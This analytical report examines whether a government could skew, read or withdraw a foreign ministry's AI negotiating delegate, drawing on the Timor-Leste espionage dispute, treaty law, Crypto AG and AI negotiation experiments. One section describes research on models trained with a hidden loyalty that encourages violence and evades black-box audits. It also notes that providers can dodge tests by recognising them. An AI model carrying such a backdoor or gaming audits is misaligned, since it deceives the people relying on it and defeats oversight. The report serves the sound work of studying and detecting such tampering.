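Carrying out such a threat would also hurt the United States. The June order took Fable away from American customers as well, and few officials would want to repeat that for a better tariff schedule. A narrower withdrawal would do less harm. Lutnick's list of approved organisations showed that the department can decide access name by name, sanctions can target one person, and a vendor can close one ministry's account. But the buyer always notices a withdrawal, and other buyers may hear of it and start looking for alternatives, as European lawmakers and Canada's prime minister urged after the June order. Each withdrawal could therefore leave the vendor's state with fewer dependent customers to threaten.

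The delegate could remain completely honest throughout. If the Kenyan team asked it whether to concede 5 units to avoid losing 8, loyal advice would be to concede, unless Washington seemed likely to repeat the demand next month.

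## Timor-Leste's treaty with Australia and the law on tainted bargains

A government that learns after signing that someone tilted its delegate will want to know whether it can undo the deal. The closest real dispute concerns a 2006 oil and gas treaty between Timor-Leste and Australia. Timor-Leste accused Australia of bugging Timorese government offices. The alleged tilt was a leak of information to Australia, and no vendor took part.

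### From the alleged bugging to a new treaty

On 20 May 2002, the day it became independent, Timor-Leste signed a treaty with Australia that gave it 90 per cent of the petroleum revenue from a shared area of seabed. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Report and Recommendations of the Compulsory Conciliation Commission between Timor-Leste and Australia* (2018), the two governments agreed to treat 20.1 per cent of Greater Sunrise, the largest known gas resource in the dispute, as lying inside that area. The rest counted as Australian, so Timor-Leste was due about 18 per cent of the field's revenue.

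Talks on a permanent sea boundary began in November 2003. Timor-Leste says that in 2004 the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) bugged government offices in Dili, the Timorese capital, to overhear preparations for the talks. The talks moved from the boundary to sharing revenue, and on 12 January 2006 the countries signed a new treaty that split Greater Sunrise's revenue equally and put the question of a permanent boundary on hold for 50 years.

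*Australia Still Fearing ‘Blow Back’ from Timor Bugging Operation* (Evans, 2026) reports that Timorese officials apparently learned the extent of the bugging only in 2012. In April 2013 Timor-Leste began an arbitration, arguing that the spying was a failure to negotiate in good faith and made the treaty invalid. Australia's federal prosecution service, the CDPP (2023), describes the evidence of Witness K, a former ASIS officer, as central to Timor-Leste's case.

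On 3 December 2013 Australian agents seized documents and data from the Canberra office of Bernard Collaery, one of Timor-Leste's lawyers. Timor-Leste sued two weeks later, as the International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014) records. In March 2014 the court ordered Australia to keep the material under seal and make sure that nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage, according to the American Society of International Law. The court also told Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers about the arbitration or future boundary talks. According to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, the court apparently accepted that a state has a right to confidential dealings with its legal advisers, though it is less clear whether national security can override that right. No court is known to have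 decided whether the right would cover a ministry's conversations with an AI delegate.

Australia offered to return the documents in 2015, and Timor-Leste dropped its case over them. Australia also prosecuted Witness K, who received a suspended sentence in 2021, and Collaery, whose prosecution the government abandoned in 2022.

The arbitrators never ruled on the spying, because Timor-Leste withdrew the claim in January 2017 as part of a wider settlement. The 2006 treaty ended that April, and the two countries signed a boundary treaty on 6 March 2018.

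| Agreement | Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise revenue | Permanent boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 treaty and 2003 agreement | About 18% | Left for later talks |
| 2006 treaty | 50% | On hold for 50 years |
| 2018 treaty | 70% or 80% | Agreed, with parts that may still move |

Under the 2018 treaty, Timor-Leste gets 80 per cent of the revenue from Greater Sunrise if a pipeline takes the gas to Darwin, in Australia, and 70 per cent if the pipeline runs to Timor-Leste, which would then gain more from construction and jobs. Timor-Leste also gets all future revenue from the other fields in the old shared area. When the commission reported in May 2018, nobody had agreed on a pipeline and Greater Sunrise had produced nothing.

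### How much the spying claim changed

Several other things had changed by the time Timor-Leste's share rose from 50 per cent to 70 or 80, so the rise does not show how much the bugging cost it.

The 2006 treaty had an exit clause. La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese research group, reported that either country could withdraw after 23 February 2013, and that in January 2013, three months before the arbitration began, officials were hinting that Timor-Leste would do so. Australia did not dispute the right to withdraw, which did not require proof of wrongdoing.

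Timor-Leste had also joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 2013, which let it force Australia into conciliation over the boundary, an option it lacked in 2006. In 2016 it became the first country to use that procedure. Australia objected that the commission had no authority over the dispute, but the commission rejected the objection. The commissioners could not impose a boundary, but they told Australia that the old shared area could not limit Timor-Leste's claim. They also told both sides that no compromise would give either exclusive control of Greater Sunrise.

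The spying claim probably did help in one respect. Under the exit clause, some of the 2006 treaty's provisions would have survived its termination. In January 2017 Australia agreed that none would, as part of a package in which Timor-Leste gave up the espionage case and a second arbitration over a gas pipeline. The Permanent Court of Arbitration report describes these steps as not strictly reciprocal, so the package was not simply a trade of the claim for full termination. But the commission saw both the pending cases and the treaty as obstacles and wanted them removed.

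The commission attributes the final agreement mainly to both countries' wish for better relations and to its own work in building trust. It was writing for two governments that had just made peace, so it probably had little reason to dwell on espionage. Deakin University's *Australia-East Timor CMATS treaty dead in the water*, by contrast, says that scrapping the treaty "effectively confirms" Australia's bad faith, which does not follow because Australia accepted an exit that the treaty already allowed. The 2006 treaty split Greater Sunrise's revenue equally, and Australia's larger share dated from before the alleged bugging, so Evans's article is wrong to say that the spying gave Australia the majority of the reserves.

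The spying claim gave Timor-Leste some leverage and kept the dispute in the news, but the exit clause and the conciliation probably did more to change the terms. Without the bugging, Timor-Leste might have got more than 50 per cent in 2006, or a treaty that left the boundary open. Nobody has published evidence of what Australian negotiators heard or how they used it.

### Fraud and corruption in the law of treaties

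Even if Timor-Leste had proved the bugging, it might not have got the treaty annulled. According to The Conversation, negotiating in bad faith breaches international law but does not by itself make the resulting treaty invalid. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows a state to challenge a treaty's validity only on the grounds listed in the convention.

Article 49 lets a state invoke fraud if another negotiating state's fraudulent conduct induced it to conclude the treaty. The Convention does not define fraud, but the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the basis for the Convention, says the term includes false statements, misrepresentations and "other deceitful proceedings" that produce a consent the state would not otherwise have given. One of the commission's jurists gave the example of an 1889 treaty between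 Italy and Ethiopia. The Amharic text let Ethiopia conduct its own foreign relations, while the Italian text, which the emperor could not read, gave that right to Italy. A skewed delegate that translated or summarised a draft could deceive a minister in much the same way.

Article 50 applies if another negotiating state, directly or indirectly, procured a state's consent by corrupting its representative. The bribe must be large enough to have a substantial influence, so a small courtesy does not count, and it must have actually produced the consent. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 863rd meeting* (1966) records members discussing Talleyrand, Napoleon's foreign minister, who took money from every government with which France negotiated. Napoleon knew, and Talleyrand still defended French interests, so nobody could say that the bribes had produced France's consent.

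Neither article has been used much. In 1966 the commission found few precedents for fraud, and one member pointed out that no treaty was known to have ceased to be binding because of corruption. No international court is publicly known to have annulled a treaty on either ground since the Convention took effect in 1980.

Timor-Leste also concluded the treaty before it joined the Convention in January 2013, so the Convention did not apply. It would have had to show that the same rule on fraud already existed in customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. It would then have had to argue that secretly listening to a government is a deceitful proceeding and that the eavesdropping induced it to sign. Eavesdropping involves no false statement to the victim, so a leak fits Article 49 less well than a skew does.

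### Applying the articles to a delegate

Suppose that Kenya signs a trade treaty with the United States, then discovers that Washington had ordered the American vendor of Kenya's AI delegate to skew the delegate. Article 50 might not cover this, even though someone has turned Kenya's adviser against Kenya, because the article protects a "representative". In 1966 the International Law Commission's chairman assumed that this meant "a human being capable of expressing a will". He was discussing insanity and had no reason to think about machines, but the commission's draft also described the document that authorises a negotiator as naming "a person". Kenya's representative would then be the minister who signed the treaty, whom nobody had bribed.

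A secret order also does not fit neatly as corruption, which one member of the commission defined as accepting an offer, promise or gift before giving consent. If Washington promised the vendor an export licence in return for the skew, that would come fairly close, except that the vendor is not Kenya's representative either. An order backed by penalties offers the vendor nothing and looks more like coercion. Article 51 of the Convention covers coercion, but it too protects only representatives.

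Kenya would have a stronger case under Article 49, which does not mention representatives. Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga, a Uruguayan member of the commission, thought that bribing a negotiator was a type of fraud. He described a state that consents because it believes its agent is defending its interests, when the agent has a secret understanding with the other side. The majority preferred a separate article on corruption, so Washington could argue that tampering with an adviser is not fraud. But his description closely fits a skewed delegate, and "deceitful proceedings" is a broad phrase. A court that accepted Kenya's facts would probably find that Article 49 covers them.

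Kenya's position would be much weaker if it had used the American delegate to negotiate a railway loan treaty with China. Both articles require misconduct by another negotiating state, and the United States would not be a negotiating state. The treaty would stand unless Kenya could show that China was responsible for the skew. The commission had a good reason for this limit, since China might know nothing about the tampering. Jiménez de Aréchaga also worried that an outside state might corrupt a negotiator so that the treaty could later be invalidated. He noted that French contract law upholds a deal when a third party has corrupted one side's agent, because the person who chose the agent should bear the consequences. Several of his colleagues agreed that a state is partly to blame for choosing its representatives badly, and a court could easily take the same view of a ministry that chose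 a foreign delegate.

Under Article 48, on error, a state can invoke a mistake about a fact that formed an essential basis of its consent, even if no one committed misconduct. But almost all the recorded cases involve geography, usually a faulty map, and a court might treat a wrong estimate of how far China would go as ordinary bad bargaining. The article also excludes a state that had reason to suspect a mistake. After the public disputes of 2025 and 2026 over what governments can demand of technology companies, Kenya would find it hard to claim it had no warning.

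### Proof and procedure

Kenya would have to prove that the delegate was skewed, that the other negotiating state was responsible, and that Kenya would not otherwise have agreed. The terms of the treaty alone would not be enough, because the commission decided in 1964 not to make an unfair bargain a ground of invalidity in itself.

To prove the first point, Kenya would need its own record of every conversation with the delegate, and ideally the exact model, so that experts could put the same questions to it again. With a hosted model, the vendor would hold the hidden instructions and might have deleted them. Proving the second point would probably require a leaked order or a witness like Witness K. The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that a victim state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the proof is in another state's exclusive control.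 That would help Kenya, but the court still required inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

Australia has never confirmed or denied the bugging. In November 2026, 22 years after the alleged operation, its lawyers spent three days in a Canberra tribunal opposing a former senator's request for documents. According to Evans, Michelle Chan, a senior foreign affairs official, testified that she had never heard a Timorese official doubt that the bugging happened. But she argued that confirming it would be a breach of trust, and that Timor-Leste might feel compelled to respond.

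Under Articles 65 to 68, a state that wants to void a treaty for fraud or corruption must notify the other party in writing, give its reasons and normally wait three months for an objection. If the other party objects, the two must look for a peaceful settlement. After a year without one, either can ask the UN secretary-general to start a conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, so Kenya could not force it into even that procedure. Kenya could also lose its claim by waiting, because under Article 45 a state that knows the facts and carries on as if the treaty were valid may no longer challenge it.

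If Kenya won, annulment would remove the treaty and let Kenya ask for its earlier position back as far as possible, but no court would write the better treaty that an honest delegate might have obtained. A buyer that signed for 50 units when it could have had 60 would fall back to its walk-away value of 40 until it negotiated again. Some bargains, such as a permanent division of resources, may leave nothing to restore.

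An exit clause would be more useful than either article in most cases. Timor-Leste used one to end the 2006 treaty without proving that anyone had spied on it.

### Ratification as a check

Many treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them, formally confirming what its negotiators signed, and this often requires a vote in parliament. Paul Reuter, a French member of the commission, said that making ratification compulsory would have helped to prevent corruption. Ratification puts the decision before people who were not bribed, and it takes time, during which an insider might come forward.

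Timor-Leste's parliament approved the 2006 treaty on 20 February 2007, 13 months after the signing. Nobody had told its members about any bugging. The treaty raised the country's share of Greater Sunrise from about 18 per cent to half, so members had a good reason to vote for it even if they objected to giving up the boundary claim for 50 years.

A skewed deal would usually look acceptable because it can still be better than no treaty. Parliament would probably notice a ruinous clause, but it could not tell from the treaty's text what else the other side would have accepted.

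A parliamentary vote could even weaken a later legal claim. The other state would argue that elected politicians had studied the treaty and wanted it, so the delegate's advice had not produced Kenya's consent. Kenya could reply that parliament had relied on the same false account as the negotiators, especially if the ministry had used the delegate to write its briefing for members.

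## What the cases share and where AI agents differ

Eleven episodes provide most of the evidence on whether a government could tilt a foreign buyer's delegate. Some, such as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the limits that Anthropic hid in Fable 5, involved no tilt against a foreign government, but they still show what an AI vendor can refuse and conceal.

| Case | State's means | Tilt | Did the vendor know? | Could buyers detect it? | How long | How it ended or came to light |
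|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher Bureau | Request | Leak | Yes | No | About 10 years | Funding ended in 1929; Yardley's book, 1931 |
| SHAMROCK | Request, with assurances | Leak | Yes | No | 30 years | Closed in 1975; Senate inquiry |
| Crypto AG | Friendship and payment, then ownership | Leak | A few executives did | They found flaws but not the cause | Early 1950s to 2018 | Secret histories reached journalists |
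| Dual_EC | Influence over a standard; a contract | Possible leak | RSA denies it | Experts found the danger, not its use | About 9 years | Snowden's documents |
| Timor-Leste | Alleged bugging | Leak | No vendor involved | No | 2004 talks | Former officer's evidence; new treaty, 2018 |
| Apple's backups | Order | Possible leak | Yes | Not by using the product | Since January 2025 | Press report; legal challenge continues |
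| Pentagon and Anthropic | Threats, then exclusion | None | Yes | Nothing to detect | Since February 2026 | Public refusal; courts disagree |
| DeepSeek | Content rules; broad duty to assist | Trained slant; no known ordered skew | Yes, of the rules | Partly, by testing | Since 2023 | Researchers' tests |
| Export order on Fable 5 | Order | Withdrawal | Yes | At once | 18 days | Access restored, with conditions |
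| Sanctions on Karim Khan | Order | Withdrawal | Yes | At once | From 2025 | He moved to a Swiss email provider |
| Hidden limits in Fable 5 | None | Weaker answers | Yes, its own choice | No known case | About two days | Anthropic disclosed them, then made them visible |

### Leaks, requests and insiders

Six of the eleven cases concern leaks, and there is no proof in any of the eleven that a government ordered a vendor to skew advice. This is only limited reassurance, because for most of the past century the products gave no advice. The closest case is Crypto AG, a vendor under state control that put worse instructions in some customers' manuals. Those instructions were a form of advice, but they were corrupted only so that intelligence agencies could read the customers' messages.

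Leaks also leave better records, such as decoded telegrams, while a skew would leave only a sensible-looking recommendation that the buyer happened to follow.

Informal cooperation mattered at least as much as law. SHAMROCK ran for 30 years on requests and verbal assurances, and the Crypto operation began with a handshake agreement. Formal orders are more prominent in the cases since 2025, but partly because companies fought or announced them, while a vendor that quietly agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court.

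The D.C. Circuit's September ruling may have made requests harder to refuse. According to the opinion, the law the court applied covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain. The threat of exclusion works only on vendors that want Pentagon business, directly or through contractors, but that probably includes most large American ones.

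Customers' tests did not expose any of the secret operations. Egypt, Italy and Argentina found flaws in Crypto machines but accepted repairs because they could not tell a planted flaw from a mistake. Outside researchers did better when they could examine the published standard for Dual_EC and the published weights for DeepSeek.

A government can also expose its own source by using it. After the 1986 bombing of a Berlin disco, President Reagan announced that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had reported the success of its mission to Tripoli. Miller writes that this revealed that the Americans were reading Libya's messages. Iran, which also used Crypto machines, knew that Libya used them and grew worried, but it did not act for six years. A skew is less likely to be exposed this way, because officials can benefit from it without quoting anything.

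The table can include only cases that somebody eventually revealed. The two longest secret operations lasted 30 years and more than 60 years, so if a state had successfully begun tilting an AI product in 2024, the operation would probably still be secret.

### A cipher machine and a delegate

A cipher machine carries a decision that someone has already made. When Tokyo told Admiral Kato in 1921 how far he could retreat, the weakness of its code let the Americans read the instruction but did not alter it. If Tokyo had asked an AI delegate whether to insist on a 10:7 naval ratio, a skew in the delegate's advice could have changed the instruction itself.

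The two products also differ in whom a tilt helps. The CIA's history of Crypto estimated that between two and six foreign countries could read customers' messages, since a weak cipher helps anyone who solves it. A hidden instruction to understate Kenya's walk-away value would help whoever was negotiating against Kenya. That makes the instruction more useful to the government behind it, but also more incriminating. Crypto's flaws were meant to pass as human error. A written instruction of that kind could not, though a bias from training could.

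A rigged cipher machine or AI agent can work against its buyer without malfunctioning. The cipher machine still delivered every message correctly, but its weakness was a mathematical fact that Crypto's own engineers could demonstrate with 100 characters of text. There is no comparable standard for judging bargaining advice. One competent adviser might tell Kenya to hold out for 60 units and another to settle for 55, and both could be honest.

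One advantage of a delegate over a human adviser is that a buyer can ask it the same question hundreds of times. Suppose an unskewed delegate's recommendations average 60 units with a standard deviation of 5 (so about two-thirds fall between 55 and 65), and a skewed delegate's average 58. No single answer would reveal the difference. With 50 answers from each, the gap would be twice its standard error, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Detecting a skew of half a unit would take about 800 answers from each, which is still manageable for a computer.

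Finding an honest delegate for the comparison is the hard part. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Pentagon testers give each new Claude model prompts that mimic real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. This testing works best when the baseline is sound and people broadly agree on what a good answer is.

Researchers have developed good tests for a related kind of cheating, in which a reseller charges for an expensive model but secretly supplies a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) compares a suspect service with the official one by probing the limits of each model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tested across 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 control comparisons. But if the vendor itself has skewed the delegate, the official service can't serve as a trusted baseline. The test is also designed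 to tolerate changes to a provider's background instructions, because honest providers make them too, so it would probably miss a skew added that way.

If a model's weights are public, a buyer can run its own copy as a reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether a service supplies the open-weight model it claims to. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider might evade detection by recognising test questions and answering them with the genuine model, or by mixing genuine answers with substituted ones.

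A copy of the weights is no help as a reference if the bias is in the weights. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger reported training three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user with extreme views was considering violence or sabotage, the models encouraged it about 70 per cent of the time if it would help this politician, and at most 1 per cent of the time if it would help a different one.

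Auditors who could only question the models and didn't know which politician to ask about found nothing, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. Auditors who knew the politician but not the trigger did a little better, but their best technique worked in only 17 per cent of attempts. When auditors knew both, automated tests brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of runs, but the original, untampered models sometimes gave similar answers. A ministry would have some idea whom to suspect, since a skewed American delegate would presumably favour the United States or one of its allies. The models tested were small by current standards, and the behaviour tested, encouraging violence, is far more blatant than slightly skewing an offer. A subtler bias might be harder to notice, though nobody has shown that it is as easy to train.

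Lamerton and Roger had more success when they checked the training data. A second AI model that read samples of the data picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the total, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. But foreign buyers rarely see a vendor's training data, and a company that publishes its model's weights may not publish the data.

Crypto had to send someone to repair or replace a machine, whereas the vendor of a hosted model can alter it between two sessions of the same talks. A buyer can at least prevent this by running a model locally and leaving it unchanged, but that model will slowly fall behind newer ones. The D.C. Circuit used this point against Anthropic, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A ministry that kept the same delegate for five years might be safe from new tampering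 and still lose to an opponent with a better one.

### Why a skew may be unlikely

A government can often gain more by reading a delegate's conversations than by changing its advice. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, the buyer lost 15 to 19 units to the leak and 10 to the skew. A leak also requires no change to the product and has a much firmer basis in American law. Leaks have also worked well. Miller reports that Crypto machines at times accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded.

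The cases support this argument, but it fails where reading is of little use. If each side already knows the other's alternatives, a government gains nothing from a leak but still gains from a skew that makes the buyer doubt its own alternatives. A government outside the talks that wants them to fail might also have little use for reading, because it has no offers of its own to adjust. No government is known to have moved from reading to skewing for either reason.

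A skew would also need help from people at the vendor, and one of them might talk. Crypto's history suggests that an operation can survive a lot of suspicion. Crypto had more than 250 employees by the mid-1970s, and executives often let them believe that the odd designs came from Siemens. Mengia Caflisch, the engineer whose ciphers worried the NSA, recalled, "Not all questions appeared to be welcome", but she stayed until 1995. When Hans Bühler and a disguised Peter Frutiger went on Swiss television in 1994, the company's chief executive denied charges he knew were true. The CIA's historians thought his performance might have saved the operation.

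Those engineers, however, had suspicions but no proof. An AI engineer who found an instruction for a delegate to understate Kenya's walk-away value could copy it in seconds, and any journalist would understand it. Employees are therefore a stronger safeguard against hidden instructions than they were against weak ciphers. They might do less to prevent a trained bias, which could be spread across thousands of ordinary-looking training examples.

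Governments also have an economic reason for restraint, since exposure could ruin the vendor's exports. Crypto lost at least half a dozen government contracts after the Bühler affair, yet the CIA's history described the operation as "alive and well" at the turn of the century. It survived partly because the US government paid to keep the company going, which was affordable for a firm with sales of about $19 million in 1975. No intelligence agency could afford to do the same for a leading AI company that had lost its foreign customers, so the threat to exports should deter a government much more now than it did then.

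But the officials who make the decision do not bear most of the loss. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's measures against it could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, and the Pentagon still defended them in court. Washington imposed the export order despite the risk to foreign sales, and two weeks of it in June gave foreign politicians a reason to look for other suppliers.

Courts might refuse to enforce an order to deceive a customer. A New York judge declined to make Apple help unlock a phone, and Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic unlawfully. These rulings are only suggestive, because no court is publicly known to have considered an order to skew a product's advice. Courts also can't rule unless someone brings a case, and the telegraph companies joined SHAMROCK against their lawyers' advice instead of bringing one. The law is probably a real barrier to orders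 but quite a weak one to requests.

In routine talks, then, skewing an AI delegate looks like a poor choice for most governments. It risks harming a valuable industry for a modest gain that they could often get more safely by reading the buyer's messages.

### When a government might accept exposure

The vendor's state has more reason to skew a larger bargain, because the damage from exposure does not grow in proportion to the gain. Suppose the state would lose 200 units in exports and trust if it were caught, and the chance of being caught is one in four. The expected loss is 50 units, so a skew that gains 10 is not worth it. In a bargain a hundred times larger, the same proportional skew would gain 1,000 units. A government that cared only about the totals would choose it even if exposure were certain.

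It could also choose a much smaller skew. Shifting the outcome by 1 per cent of the larger total would still gain 100 units, twice the expected loss, and would not stand out from the normal variation between answers.

Long-lasting agreements increase the temptation. The buyer might discover the skew years later and still be unable to reopen the deal. A government that had just settled the most important bargain it would ever make would also care less about damage to the vendor's reputation. A bargain over shared futures is therefore more worrying than one over a fishing quota, even though the technical means of tilting a delegate are the same.

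Reagan's speech offers some historical support. To justify air strikes on Libya, he revealed enough to endanger one of America's best intelligence sources. He may not have realised how much he was revealing, so it is unclear whether he weighed the danger to the source. The measures against Anthropic are better evidence that officials will knowingly harm a leading domestic company when they believe, or say they believe, that national security requires it.

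The high-stakes negotiations in the table provide less support. American officials read other parties' messages during the Washington Naval Conference, the Camp David talks and the Iranian hostage crisis, and there is no evidence that they altered any. They had far less opportunity to interfere because there was no delegate to skew, so we can infer little from their restraint about what they would have done with one.

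Intelligence agencies also have a reason to object to a skew. An agency that expects to read a ministry's conversations for the next 20 years would not want to lose that access over one negotiation. But it might have been saving the access for a negotiation like this one, if the outcome is a permanent division of resources.

Buyers should also become more careful as the stakes rise. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto, and a major power negotiating over its long-term future would probably insist on its own models, several teams of advisers and a long review. Smaller states may not have a comparable model. Their officials might also have relied on one foreign delegate for so long that even the people checking its advice had learned to think about the problem in its terms. The argument is therefore strongest for states with much at stake and few alternatives.

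AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the US government in the D.C. Circuit case, argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create a risk even if the vendor has no intent to sabotage. A foreign ministry could make the same argument about a hosted American model. Applied strictly, though, that standard would exclude every hosted model that the ministry's own government did not run, including those from vendors with spotless records.

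## Choosing a delegate for a bargain that cannot be reopened

A ministry that ruled out every foreign hosted model would usually end up with a weaker delegate, and weakness has a cost too. Suppose a strong foreign delegate would bring the buyer 60 units if nobody tilts it and 45 if somebody does, while a weaker home-built one would bring 55. If the chance of a tilt is *p*, the foreign delegate brings 60 − 15*p* on average. That is more than 55 as long as *p* is below one third. In general:

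break-even chance of a tilt = loss from using the weaker delegate / loss from a tilt

In this case, the break-even threshold is 5 divided by 15, or about 33 percent. The home-built delegate also carries some risk, since a foreign service could recruit one of its engineers. If a tilt in either delegate would lose the state 15 units, the foreign delegate is still the better choice as long as its risk of being tilted is less than about 33 percentage points higher than the home-built delegate's.

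### Why a clean record says little

A vendor's average record over past negotiations can badly mislead a ministry about the chance of a tilt. Suppose a vendor has served foreign ministries in a hundred negotiations, and its government tilted the delegate only in the most important one. The average chance is 1 per cent, far below one third, but the chance for the ministry in that negotiation was 100 per cent.

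*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) explains why a government might behave like this. A cracked code or a double agent is useful only while the other side doesn't know about it, and each use risks giving it away. The government therefore has a reason to save it for an event that matters.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied the same reasoning to secret ways into a rival's computers. In their model, a government decides each year whether to use such a resource, knowing what is at stake that year but not what will be at stake later. The decision depends partly on the resource's *stealth*, the chance that it will still work next year if the government uses it now, and its *persistence*, the chance that it will still work next year if the government waits.

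They illustrate the model with a die, so the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6. Suppose the resource lasts indefinitely while unused but has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each use, and the government values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's. The government then does best to wait for a 4 or higher before using the resource. In international affairs, however, a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, the government does best under the same formula to wait for 16 or 32.

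High stealth has the opposite effect. If using a resource doesn't reduce its chance of surviving, the government should use it every time, however low the stakes. Copying a delegate's stored conversations comes close to meeting that condition, because the buyer sees nothing. A skew is riskier because it changes advice that the buyer reads and may leave written evidence. A ministry should therefore expect leaks even in ordinary talks, but skews mainly in exceptional ones.

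*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes how an adviser whose motives are uncertain can build a reputation by giving accurate information for a long time, and in some situations then gain by using that reputation to deceive. Ten years of honesty from a vendor are therefore good evidence about its next routine negotiation but much weaker evidence about a permanent treaty. If the treaty settles everything, the vendor's state also has no reason to save its secret influence over the delegate for a later negotiation.

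These models assume that governments calculate well, but real governments may not. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the makers of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, may have given too little weight to the harm of breaking a precedent against industrial sabotage. A government could also be too cautious, but a ministry can't rely on that. It should compare the importance of its own negotiation with that of all the others in which the vendor's state could use the same trick.

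### What a weaker delegate loses

The other half of the calculation is easier to measure, because researchers have run many thousands of negotiations between AI agents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 of them with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a purchasing agent that knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a selling agent that did not.

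Some of the trials paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2 per cent. The gap was much larger between sellers. Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, a GPT-5.2 seller kept 62.1 per cent and a GPT-5-mini seller kept 47.7 per cent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tested older models in consumer sales, also found that the choice of seller model mattered more than that of buyer model.

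If the surplus is 40 units, as in the running example, those gaps are worth about 1 unit to a buyer and nearly 6 to a seller. If a tilt loses either side 15 units, the break-even chance of a tilt would be about 7 per cent for the buyer and 38 per cent for the seller. The 5 units assumed above are therefore near the top of the range. Most treaty talks have no buyer or seller, so a ministry can't look up which figure applies to it. But if its position is closer to the buyer's, even a modest suspicion of the foreign delegate should be enough for it to choose the weaker one.

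In Liang and Xu's trials, negotiations using the lowest tier of models ended in a loss-making deal for one side 19.2 per cent of the time, even though the agents' instructions told them to refuse such deals. The figure was 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the flagships. Two early models that do not reason step by step before answering caused nearly all the failures. A home-built delegate can therefore be somewhat weaker than the best models without being dangerous, and a simple program could check every offer against the buyer's walk-away value.

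A high general ranking does not guarantee good bargaining. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3 per cent of the surplus when it sold to the other companies' flagships. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models available in late 2025, similarly found that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but clearly underperformed as a buyer. AI companies have since replaced all these models, so a ministry would have to repeat such tests on the ones it is considering.

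In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week trading real belongings of 69 employees without anyone approving the deals. In some parallel runs, the company secretly gave about half the participants its smallest model, Haiku 4.5, instead of its strongest at the time, Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12.

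People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice, and they gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings as everyone else gave theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. The sample was small and friendly, and a ministry would examine a treaty more carefully than an employee examines a small personal sale. Still, a buyer's satisfaction with its delegate seems to be poor evidence that the delegate did well.

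A ministry can make up for some weakness with good instructions, though the evidence is mixed. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warmth, dominance and planning all affected performance in a competition of about 120,000 negotiations, for which participants wrote the agents' instructions. But in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. In Liang and Xu's trials, the division depended most on how patient the instructions made each side. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini faced each other, the buyer's share was about 67 per cent if the buyer was the patient side and 26 per cent if the seller was.

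That range is more than twice the effect of swapping the two models, which suggests that a single hidden line about the buyer's impatience might do a lot of damage. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the damage, because both agents in the experiment knew how patient each side was, whereas a secret line in Kenya's delegate would not change what the Americans believed about Kenya.

### The options compared

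| Option | Stops a leak? | Stops a skew? | Stops a withdrawal? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-built model | Yes, if run at home | Yes, unless it starts from foreign weights | Yes | Training; weaker bargaining |
| Open weights, run locally | Yes | Only a skew added after release | Yes, for the current version | Usually behind the best closed models |
| Foreign closed model, frozen and run locally | Yes | Only a skew added after delivery | Yes, after delivery | Vendor must hand over its weights; the model ages |
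| Hosted model from a third country | No | No | No | Fewer good vendors |
| One delegate that all sides inspect | Yes, if each side runs its own copy | Makes it harder to hide | Yes, if each side runs its own copy | Slow to agree; reveals how each side's delegate bargains |
| AI for analysis only | No | Partly | No, but it does less harm | Staff and time |

The answers for locally run models depend on the buyer controlling the surrounding software and the network, and on the finding in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon that a vendor cannot reach or alter a model after delivering it.

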